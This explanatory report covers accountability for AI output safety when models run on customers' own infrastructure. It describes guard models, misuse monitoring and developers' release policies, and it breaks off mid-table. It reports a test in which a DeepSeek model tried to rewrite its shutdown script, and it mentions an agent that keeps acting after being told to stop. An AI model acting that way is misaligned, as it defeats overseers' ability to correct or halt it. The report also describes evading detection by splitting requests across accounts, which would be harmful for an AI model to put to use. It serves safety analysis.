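# Who is accountable for output safety when AI models run on customer infrastructure

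## What changes when a model runs on the customer's own infrastructure?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers a developer sets during training. Companies usually rent access to a model, sending each request (the prompt) over the internet to the developer or a cloud company, whose computers run the model and return an answer (the output). Whoever operates those computers can block a dangerous request, record it and close the account of a customer who keeps sending more.

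Some companies instead run a model on machines they control, in their own data centre or on rented servers. Confidential text then stays inside the company, but so does the evidence of anything that goes wrong. The firm that trained the model may have no way to see a harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, a discriminatory decision or help with a crime, or to stop the next one. Several companies have usually contributed to such an answer, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible.

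### The parties

Some developers, the companies or groups that train models, publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes a model open-weight. A model whose weights are never published is closed, even when a copy runs in a customer's building. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guidance for companies, open-source software generally comes under standard licences with broad rights, whereas developers often attach their own terms to weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source.

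Most downloads go through a model repository, a website that stores weights and distributes copies. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the largest repository, Hugging Face, hosts more than 3 million models and that the chipmaker Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for it in September 2026. A cloud provider rents out computers and often sells access to models it hosts. Tooling vendors sell the software around a model, such as content filters and programs that record what the model does. The deploying firm uses the model in its own product or operations, and the end user, an employee or a customer, types the question.

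One company can fill several of these positions. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) give the example of OpenAI, which does research, supplies models and runs its own chatbot. Their paper, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted relationships between some 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They argue that responsibility fragments when many organisations build a system together, and that mapping the links is a first step towards repairing this. But a record that one company supplies another does not show which of them could have caught a given bad answer.

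### Where someone can step in

There are nine points at which a company can shape or stop an output, in roughly this order:

1. Training. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and to handle others with care. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning) and so change that behaviour.
2. System prompt. The deploying firm writes standing instructions that precede every conversation, for instance to discuss nothing but insurance.
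3. Input filter. Software checks the user's message before the model receives it. The checker is often a guard model, a separate classifier that compares text with a content policy.
4. Output filter. The same kind of software checks the answer before the user sees it.
5. Logging. The system stores prompts and outputs so that someone can examine them later.
6. Misuse monitoring. Analysts and software search the stored activity, across sessions and accounts, for abuse that a single exchange does not show. A user might, for example, split a forbidden task into ten harmless-looking questions.
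7. Human review. A person reads the exchanges that the software has flagged, or approves an answer before it goes out.
8. Account suspension. Whoever runs the service cuts off an abusive customer or user.
9. Model update. The developer releases a corrected version and, where it can, withdraws the old one.

Training and updates change the model's weights, and the behaviour they instil is a model-level safeguard. The other points are system-level safeguards, which exist only where somebody sets them up and keeps them running. Several also depend on logging. Without stored records, nobody can search for patterns, a reviewer sees at most the exchange in front of them, and there is little evidence to support a suspension. It therefore matters a great deal who holds the logs.

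### Five arrangements

The developer has the most control when customers use its own API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), because it runs the model, filters the traffic and can suspend the deploying firm. However, it typically sees the firm's account but not the person asking each question.

When a firm buys the same model through a cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider runs the computers and takes over much of the filtering, the record-keeping and the power to suspend access. The developer still decides what the weights contain, and its contract with the cloud provider determines how much it learns about how they are used.

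A closed model can also run on the customer's premises. For the most advanced models this is very recent: Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), dated 2 December 2026, announces that Anthropic's Claude models can run in customers' own data centres. AWS installs and operates the equipment, and neither company can access the data on it, according to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026). Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the equipment stays connected to one of AWS's regular cloud regions, so AWS can still manage it without seeing the conversations.

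An air-gapped installation has no network connection, so corrections have to arrive on a physical medium, and the developer learns about a problem only if the customer reports it. After delivery, the developer can rely only on the contract and any protections it has already built in.

With a self-hosted open-weight model, the developer's control may shrink to the terms of the licence. The customer downloads the weights, can alter them, and chooses the software that runs them. The developer has no account to close and cannot recall the copy, so there is no "kill switch" (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

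The table shows who usually controls each point. "Firm" means the deploying firm. Account suspension has two rows because a supplier can suspend the firm's account, and the firm can suspend a person's account.

| Moderation point | Developer's API | Through a cloud provider | Closed, on premises | Closed, air-gapped | Self-hosted open-weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, then firm if it fine-tunes |
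| System prompt | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Input and output filters | Developer; firm can add its own | Cloud provider; firm can add its own | Supplier provides, firm can add its own | Supplier provides, firm runs | Firm, often with a vendor's guard model |
| Logging | Developer and firm | Cloud provider and firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Misuse monitoring | Developer | Cloud provider, sometimes with developer | Firm | Firm | Firm |
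| Human review | Developer and firm | Cloud provider and firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Suspending the firm | Developer | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Nobody remotely; the contract can end | Nobody |
| Suspending an end user | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Model update | Developer | Developer and cloud provider | Developer and cloud provider | Developer delivers, firm installs | Firm |

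Individual contracts change some of these entries. Under zero data retention, for example, the developer or cloud provider discards prompts and outputs after processing a request, so it has no logs of them even though the model runs on its own machines.

Many firms use an open-weight model hosted by a managed inference company, so open weights alone do not put a firm in the last column. The host then has roughly the same role as the cloud provider in the second arrangement. Cooley notes that such hosts may offer contractual protections and established security controls that a firm would lack on its own.

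The table shows who could act, not necessarily who does. Some firms do not know which column applies to them. In a September 2026 survey, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. The sample was small (102 respondents), but a firm that does not know which model it runs is unlikely to have a plan for filtering its output.

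### Why firms take this on

Companies most often name confidentiality as their reason for running AI on their own infrastructure. In a survey of enterprise leaders in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region by the research company Omdia, 55% chose company-owned, on-premises infrastructure for at least part of their AI. Among these, 30% named privacy and security as a main reason, 22% reliability and 21% regulatory compliance, according to Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns*. Schneider Electric, which commissioned the survey, sells data-centre equipment, and "at least part" could mean a single small model. VentureBeat's figures suggest a more modest trend. Of the 62 enterprises that named the platforms they were considering for the coming year, 8% listed their own or a co-located cluster of AI chips and 5% a self-managed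 open-source system.

Distrust of the big developers has added to the pressure to run models independently. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic began to keep all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days, and that many business customers objected. Some executives fear that their know-how will end up in a competitor's product, though OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not train on business customers' data. The wish to avoid depending on these developers is now called "AI sovereignty", which *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) defines as an organisation's ability to control its own AI infrastructure, data, models and policies.

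Open models can also save money. According to Mozilla, the best open model costs 60% as much as the leading closed one and scores three points lower on a widely used index of capability. At Vercel, whose gateway passes software developers' requests on to many different models, the open-weight share of traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, Gillin reports. This is good evidence that firms want open-weight models but poor evidence that they run the models themselves, because a gateway mostly forwards requests to models on other companies' computers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a figure closer to ordinary corporate practice, reporting that about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June. Three companies still account for roughly 88% of US enterprises'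 production API use, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026).

Firms that move a model in-house take over a good deal of work. "You're trading control for responsibility, right?" Rob Gregory, security chief at the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini. Cooley's list of that work includes controlling access, monitoring usage, safeguarding against inappropriate content, fixing security holes and complying with privacy and breach-notification rules.

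### A health insurer's chatbot

A hypothetical German health insurer downloads an open-weight model from a repository and fine-tunes it on its benefit rules, letters to members, and leaflets about common illnesses. It buys a guard model from a tooling vendor to check questions and answers, installs everything on machines rented from a cloud provider, and offers the result to its policyholders as a chatbot. The model's developer does not know the chatbot exists. The cloud provider supplies working machines and does not read the conversations. No doctor or nurse checks an answer before it goes out.

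IT Finanzmagazin's *AOK Plus* (2026) describes a similar real case. AOK Plus, a German health insurance fund, is extending its service to policyholders with AI agents from outside vendors in an EU cloud, although the vendors supply far more of the system than in the invented case.

German law already limits where such a chatbot may run. Section 393 of the fifth book of the Social Code (SGB V) covers cloud services in the statutory health system, to which around 90% of the population belongs, according to Inside Privacy's *Germany enacts stricter requirements for the processing of health data*. The section has applied in its present form since July 2024 and binds both health insurance funds and care providers, according to Deloitte Legal's *Use of cloud services in the healthcare sector*. The cloud service needs an auditor's report (a "type 2" attestation) under C5, the security catalogue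 of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, and funds may process health data only in certain regions, according to BVMed, the association of German medical technology companies. The insurer's rented machines meet these conditions, which protect the policyholder's data but don't address the quality of the chatbot's advice.

Suppose a policyholder describes chest pain late on a Friday and asks whether it can wait until Monday. The chatbot says it can, and the policyholder has a heart attack on Sunday. Worries about this kind of error have some basis. In an interview, AOK's *Studie* (2026), the psychologist Marvin Kopka explains that he tested several versions of ChatGPT on health questions and found shortcomings in the answers. Those were general-purpose chatbots, so an insurer's fine-tuned model could do better or worse.

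The failure could have several causes. The developer may have trained the model badly for medical questions. Fine-tuning on reassuring leaflets may have made the model less likely to send people to the emergency room. The guard model may screen for insults and instructions for self-harm but have no category for false reassurance. Or the insurer may have decided that an on-call nurse was too expensive.

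### Three meanings of accountability

"Who is accountable?" can mean three different things here, and the answers need not match.

Accountability can mean owing duties to a regulator. A public authority can demand documents, order changes and impose fines before anyone is hurt. The insurer could break such a duty even if its chatbot has never given a bad answer, for example by failing to keep records the law requires.

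Accountability can also mean liability to an injured person. The policyholder, or a surviving family, seeks compensation in a civil court, where the parties argue over what harm occurred, what caused it, and whose fault or defective product was responsible. Without logs, it is hard to establish what the chatbot wrote or why the guard model let it through.

The last sense of accountability is contractual. The developer's licence may forbid certain uses, the cloud provider's terms may limit what it pays if something fails, and the guard-model vendor may have promised a level of accuracy or nothing at all. Companies can also agree on an indemnity, in which one promises to cover specified legal losses of the other. Cooley warns that self-hosted open-weight models may come without an indemnity for copyright claims or for harmful or inaccurate outputs. The policyholder has signed none of these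 contracts. The contracts generally cannot take away an injured person's claim, but they determine which company ultimately bears the cost of paying it.

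## Which safeguards travel with the model and which stay behind?

The insurer's download contained the weights, some configuration files, a licence and a model card, which is the developer's own description of the model, its tests and its limits. Any caution the developer trained into the model is in the weights, so the insurer has that too. The developer kept its filters, its staff who search stored records for abuse, and its power to close an account.

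### What refusal training puts into the weights

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model will continue nearly any text, including instructions for a crime. The developer then trains it further, on requests paired with good responses or by rewarding the responses that graders prefer. Each round slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until a refusal becomes the most likely reply to a request for, say, help with a weapon. The tendency to refuse is spread across the weights, not stored in a list of banned topics that a customer could inspect, so the model keeps it on any machine that runs those weights.

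OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company built safeguards into two open-weight models. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biology, out of the training text. It then used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, to teach the models to refuse unsafe requests and resist jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around the rules). It also taught them to rank instructions by origin, so that the deploying firm's standing instructions outrank a user's message.

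The ranking of instructions travels only partly with the model. It depends on a message format that labels who wrote each part of a conversation and which parts the user should see, and the deploying firm's software has to apply those labels. If the insurer's programmers put "discuss nothing but insurance" in the same slot as the policyholder's question, the model has no reliable way to rank one above the other.

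Refusal training does little for the chest-pain question, because the policyholder's request is legitimate and the model needs to answer it correctly. Medical competence is also in the weights, and it can differ a lot between two models from the same release. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, the larger gpt-oss model scored 57.6% and the smaller one 42.5%, both at their highest reasoning setting. On the hard subset, they scored 30.0% and 10.8%. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, while the larger one needs a chip with 80 GB, so a firm on a tight budget has a reason to pick the weaker one. OpenAI states that the models do not replace a medical professional and that it does not intend them for diagnosis or treatment.

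Others can weaken trained refusals after release, and OpenAI acknowledges that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

### What stays on the developer's servers

A file of model weights does not include an output filter, which is a separate program that runs between the model and the user. Misuse monitoring requires stored traffic, preferably from many customers, because one firm's logs may contain too little of a pattern for anyone to notice it. A provider can suspend a customer's account, but a downloaded copy of the model runs without one.

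A firm that downloads a model's weights and adds nothing gets the model without the provider's guardrails, and one recent test suggests how much that can matter. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4 model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November 2026, according to the journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. These figures come from a news site and cover one behaviour under test conditions, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

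A firm can lose the safeguards on a developer's servers almost without noticing. On the download page for its open-weight model *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, the French developer Mistral AI explains how to point its coding tool at a local server instead of the company's API. The change takes a few lines in a configuration file, and the tool looks the same to the user. But requests no longer pass through Mistral's computers, so any safeguards running there can't act on them.

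### What developers tell the firms that run their models

OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss model card that "in some contexts" firms will need extra safeguards to replicate the system-level protections of its API and products. It called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people will build the systems around these models and make their own decisions about safety. Each firm has to judge whether its own use is one of those contexts. A chatbot that answers policyholders' health questions almost certainly needs the extra safeguards.

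Mistral reportedly goes further by making whoever deploys Medium 3.5 primarily responsible for safety controls suited to the use, with no minimum standard for them. This account of the model card comes from *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, an entry by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policy documents. ConductAtlas says it paraphrased the card and inferred part of this from how such cards usually read, so Mistral's actual wording may be weaker or stronger. ConductAtlas also mentions the model's resistance to users who try to override the system prompt, which would travel with the weights.

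The model card that DeepSeek (2026) published for V4 in April has sections on architecture, licensing, intended uses and training data, but none on safety tests or safeguards. Under "Acceptable Use Policy", DeepSeek refers API customers to its terms of service and people who download the weights to the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence. A firm that moves from the API to its own servers therefore learns that different terms apply, but gets no advice on how to replace DeepSeek's filters. For a version of V4 released in August, the chipmaker NVIDIA wrote its own card, in which it makes users responsible for inputs and outputs and for adding guardrails before deployment.

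None of this helps the insurer much. To plan its own filters, it would need test results for the model with the developer's filters switched off, broken down by type of request. DeepSeek's newer policy, published in December, moves somewhat in that direction. According to 程, the company commits to stating in each model card that it has evaluated the model, which risk areas it covered, the main results and why they supported release.

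### How a guard model works

A firm that wants to replace the missing filter usually starts with a guard model. For the insurer's chatbot, the check would run in four steps:

1. Policy. Somebody writes down what counts as a violation. The insurer might write that an answer must never advise a person with possible symptoms of a heart attack to wait.
2. Classification. The guard model reads the question, the answer or the whole conversation and judges whether it breaks the policy. Many guard models express the judgement as a score between 0 and 1.
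3. Threshold. The firm chooses the score above which it treats the text as a violation. A low threshold catches more bad answers and also stops more good ones.
4. Action. The software blocks the answer, replaces it with a fixed message, passes it to a person or merely records it.

Guard models differ mainly in where the policy comes from. Meta trained its Llama Guard models on a set list of hazard categories, and they work best on the hazards in that list. In 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight guard models fine-tuned from gpt-oss. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, these models read a policy supplied by the firm using them each time they check something, and can judge single messages, replies or full chats. On its *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page, OpenAI says the firm can see the model's reasoning as well as its verdict, and can adjust the amount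 of reasoning to favour care or speed. OpenAI advises against showing the raw reasoning to ordinary users.

The second design suits the insurer better, because "false reassurance about chest pain" is unlikely to be on any standard list. But a doctor then has to write a policy precise enough for software to apply, which is difficult. If the insurer's chatbot is also built on gpt-oss, the guard model would be derived from the same weights as the model it checks, and a gap in medical knowledge that produced a wrong answer could also lead the guard model to approve it.

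### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a service handles one million messages a day and one in a thousand is harmful. A guard model that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would catch 900 harmful messages a day and flag 9,990 harmless ones.

Of the 1,000 harmful messages, it catches 900 and misses 100. Of the 999,000 harmless ones, it flags 9,990. That makes 10,890 flags, of which about 8% are real. In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, harmless messages so outnumber harmful ones that even a small *f* makes most flags false.

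A reviewer who spends one minute on each flag can clear 360 in a day with six hours of reviewing. Clearing the day's flags therefore takes about 30 reviewers on duty every day, including weekends. If each works five days a week, that requires about 42 employees, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. They would spend more than nine-tenths of their time reading harmless messages. If each flag takes three minutes, which seems more realistic for a medical conversation, the number of employees needed triples to about 127.

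The table shows what happens when one part of the case changes. The numbers are illustrative and follow from the assumptions above.

| Case | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | False alarms | Flags that are real | Reviewers on duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% | about 30 |
| Catch rate rises to 99% | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% | about 30 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 999 | 47% | about 5 |
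| A second check clears 90% of false alarms and keeps 95% of real flags | 855 | 145 | 999 | 46% | about 5 |

A better catch rate protects more people but barely changes the reviewers' workload. Fewer false alarms make that workload manageable. The second check, perhaps a larger guard model that reads only what the first one flagged, reduces the workload nearly as much but misses 45 more messages. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes. Two similar models may well wrongly flag the same harmless sentence, which would leave more for reviewers to read.

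The formula also explains why a vendor's test results can mislead. Developers often test classifiers on collections with a large share of harmful examples, because testing is slow when harmful cases are rare. If half the examples are harmful, 99% of the same guard model's flags are correct, simply because the mix of messages is different. A buyer should therefore ask for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and ask what the test messages were. Rates measured on English insults are weak evidence of how the model will handle a German policyholder's worried message about a tight chest.

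The review workload is more manageable at the insurer's scale. If its chatbot handles 20,000 messages a day at the same rates, the guard model flags about 218, of which 18 are real, and misses two real ones. At three minutes each, the flagged messages take about eleven hours to review, so two nurses could clear them in a day. But the missed messages add up to about 730 a year, and more reviewers wouldn't find them because reviewers see only what the guard model flags.

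The software's response to a flag matters as much as the threshold for raising one. If the software blocks every flagged answer, about 200 people a day with harmless questions get no answer. If it instead adds a line telling the reader to call 112, the European emergency number, a false alarm does almost no harm. The insurer could set a very low threshold for adding that line and a much higher one for blocking.

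### How many firms run without filters

Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, published in the trade publication SecurityWeek, that many organisations adopting open-weight models are not addressing the risks that come with them. This is plausible, but it does not establish what percentage of deployments lack a filter.

Such a percentage is hard to obtain. The developer cannot supply it because it does not know who runs its model. Download counts include researchers, hobbyists and automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly. An internet scan can find model servers left open to the public, but most corporate servers sit behind a firewall, and the exposed ones may have unusually careless operators. A scan also cannot easily tell whether a filter exists, since many firms put it in the application in front of the model. Surveys depend on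 respondents knowing the answer, and more than a quarter of the enterprises in VentureBeat's September survey could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

An auditor inside the firm could more easily check the chatbot by sending it a few hundred test messages, including some the policy forbids, and counting how many of the forbidden ones get through. The result would cover one deployment, and the insurer would learn more about its own exposure from it than from an industry average.

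### Release as the developer's last decision

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. Any judgement about whether the model is safe enough without filters has to come before release.

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026, setting out how it would decide whether to open-source a model. The summary had disappeared from its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that gives no reason for the removal. Press accounts agree on the main points, but it is uncertain whether the policy stands in exactly this form.

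DeepSeek approves models separately for two channels, its own web and API service and the release of weights, ChinaTechNews reports. It assesses the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, it asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that channel reduce the risk enough. Before releasing weights, it repeats the tests with its service-level protections switched off. This is meant to approximate what outsiders receive, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*.

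DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers, separately for each area of risk:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may release it after the normal assessment.
- L2: the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain red lines, apply protections (preferably ones that still work after release) and consider releasing it in stages. An internal ethics committee has to approve.
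- L3: the model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if the analysis shows a safety margin below the red lines, which it records internally. The committee has to approve here too, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability is the most useful of these options for anyone downstream, because the change is in the weights and goes wherever they go. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent also plan to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to limit the risks of releasing weights.

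This is a considerable change from a year earlier, when Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have tested its V3.2 model for safety before release. DeepSeek still has a lot of discretion, because the committee has at least seven members from the company's own departments and outside experts join only when DeepSeek invites them. 程 notes that the company has yet to show how it will quantify the safety margin. The journalist 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will follow their own rules when doing so costs them money.

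A subtler weakness is that the tiers shift over time. L1 means "weaker than the best model anyone can already download", so every strong release by a competitor raises the limit for L1. If several developers reason like this, each release can seem to add little risk while the total grows. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, since 程 requires the company to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. It is unclear how much weight the committee would give the cumulative contribution.

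OpenAI compared the larger gpt-oss model with fixed thresholds for dangerous capability, which DeepSeek's tiers lack, and also with other open models. It tested versions that its staff had deliberately modified to be more harmful, and concluded that even these stayed below the threshold in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. 程 describes tests without guardrails but mentions none on modified copies. Tests without guardrails show what a careless firm would be running, but tests on modified copies are needed to show what a hostile user could make of the model.

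DeepSeek also defends openness on safety grounds. According to 观察者网, it argues that local deployment keeps data under the user's control and lets firms tailor their defences instead of depending on a single supplier. The insurer's doctors could write a better policy on chest pain than a developer serving the whole world, if the insurer pays for their time. No upstream developer is likely to write one for them, since a chatbot's false reassurance falls outside the four risk areas that DeepSeek checks before release.

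## How can a developer detect misuse when the customer holds the data or the hardware?

A developer that keeps its model closed can monitor for abuse after release if it can see the traffic, but the customers with the most confidential data are the least willing to share it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each tried to resolve this conflict by leaving the records with the customer and using software to monitor for abuse. Closed models have since begun to run on customers' own premises, where it is much less clear that anyone outside is monitoring their use.

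### Why a single check is not enough

A filter that checks one exchange at a time cannot connect requests made on different days. Someone planning to break into a company's network might ask on Monday how a login system works, on Wednesday for a script that checks many machines at once, and on Friday what administrators look for in their logs. Security staff make such requests every day, so a filter has no good reason to block any of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives a similar example, in which each request looks like ordinary research and only the whole set suggests an attempted cyberattack.

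A hypothetical example shows how much combining questions helps detection. Suppose one user in 100,000 is preparing an attack, and attackers ask each of these questions three times as often as other users do. By Bayes' rule, each question multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by three, so after *n* questions the odds are 3^*n* to 99,999. After one question the probability is 0.003%, which is too low to act on. It rises to 0.24% after five questions and 37% after ten, which is high enough to justify a review. But if the attacker divides the ten questions among four accounts, with at most three per account, no account exceeds 0.03%, and the detector has to work out that the four accounts belong together.

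In practice, 37% would be too high, because the ten questions are not independent evidence. An engineer testing her own firm's defences might also ask all ten in a week, so someone who can read the conversations in context usually needs to review a flag like this.

The model itself can also go wrong. OpenAI gives the example of an agent (a model that carries out a long task by taking actions on its own) that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. The individual steps in such a task may not look alarming.

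Detecting misuse over time therefore requires some record of past activity, though not necessarily the text. A system could keep one running number per account, like the odds above, and delete the conversations. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the security industry has worked with such derived measures for a generation, and that the hard part is verifying them. If security analysts learn in March what a new kind of attack looks like, they cannot go back and score February's conversations, because only the numbers are left. They also cannot check whether an old alert was right. Keeping the text solves both problems but creates a large store of other people's confidential information.

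### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Claude Fable 5 arrived on AWS on 9 June 2026, AWS introduced it as a way to offer the abilities of Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful class of models, to a wider public with added safeguards. According to AWS News (2026), one safeguard filters single requests and passes harmful prompts, in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, to another Claude model, Opus 4.8. Customers also had to opt in to data sharing, and Anthropic required 30 days' retention. The rule also applied to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

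OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default, but leaves out the prompts and answers of customers it has approved for zero data retention. Anthropic had largely worked the same way. But it ended the exemption for its "covered models", the Mythos class and future models of similar ability, as Сизов (2026) explains in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*. The change angered firms that handle a lot of confidential material.

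Anthropic defended retaining customer data by arguing that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and discarding it at once is not sufficient. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, from fraud to cyberattacks, some of it with login credentials stolen from business customers. It gives no counts, so outsiders cannot judge how much abuse the retained data exposed. The stolen credentials are the most persuasive example, since a firm gains from the monitoring as much as anyone when a thief is using its account.

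The customers' objections were partly practical. A company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Some firms also work under rules that limit who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic employee checking a flag is not among those allowed. A stored copy could also be stolen or demanded by a court. The rule was simple and gave investigators the actual text, but it required storing that text where many regulated firms could not allow it.

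### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI saw an opening. On 19 August it previewed a system in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and presented it as a way to go on offering zero data retention while still looking across interactions. Private Safety Processing works roughly like this:

1. A customer's program sends a request and OpenAI's model answers it.
2. The prompt and answer go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI also described an alternative in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
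3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together.
4. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity.
5. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to take action against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

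OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention. It keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI promises that no employee can read the conversations, which is a considerably weaker assurance than promising that none of its systems can. The difference matters for some secrets. Software that judges whether ten conversations add up to an attack has to read them in plain text at some point, whoever holds the keys the rest of the time. A customer therefore has to trust the program OpenAI wrote, including what it records and what the next update changes.

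The rollout began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective. By 23 November, OpenAI's data documentation listed the system as a regular option. OpenAI must still approve customers for zero data retention before they can use it, and they must set up their own storage and meet further technical and operational requirements. It is unclear how many have done so.

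The documentation also describes two arrangements that were less prominent in August. OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer after notifying them in writing. Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. OpenAI does not say there who holds the keys to these logs, and refers readers to an appendix of its technical white paper. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI uses only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content the classifiers have flagged.

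So OpenAI can do to one customer roughly what Anthropic did to all customers of its strongest models. The two companies did differ in August, but less than the headlines suggested. A firm signing up for zero data retention may want to ask what would trigger each of these arrangements and how much notice "in advance" means.

Convective's complaint that zero data retention is one name for several separate promises also applies here. Zero data retention doesn't cover some of OpenAI's features. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning job records on its servers until the customer deletes them, whatever retention setting the customer has chosen for its chats.

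### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, together with the release of Fable 5.1. It says it designed the safeguards with more than 100 customers and the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Eight members of a security group for large US financial firms helped define the requirements. The group's chief executive, Scott DePasquale, told Help Net Security (*Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*) that the questions included who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data.

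The customer can keep activity records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of these records for serious abuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for logins that may have been stolen. These systems send flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them.

Customers opt in separately to customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A firm that chooses the storage but not the automated review may therefore still have Anthropic employees looking at flagged material. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

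The Stack points out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but may do so under their own retention policies. Short retention periods could make misuse harder to detect. If a bank deletes its records after a week, only part of the evidence of a month-long attack will be available at any time. Anthropic's announcement mentions a rolling window but gives no minimum length.

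The sign-up page for Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a phased rollout to eligible customers. Filling in the form does not guarantee access. Anthropic aimed to make the system broadly available in the autumn, but it is uncertain whether it had done so by early December. In the meantime, eligible customers may use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with plain zero data retention.

That interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own argument. In June, Anthropic held that checking each exchange and then deleting it was not safe enough for these models, but in September it accepted this for a few months. It seems more likely that Anthropic accepted a temporary gap to keep its customers than that it considered the eligible firms low-risk. Many of those firms are large and regulated, so they may be unlikely to plan attacks themselves, but stolen credentials were one of Anthropic's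 main worries, and thieves have good reason to steal them from large firms.

The table sets the two systems side by side.

| Question | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
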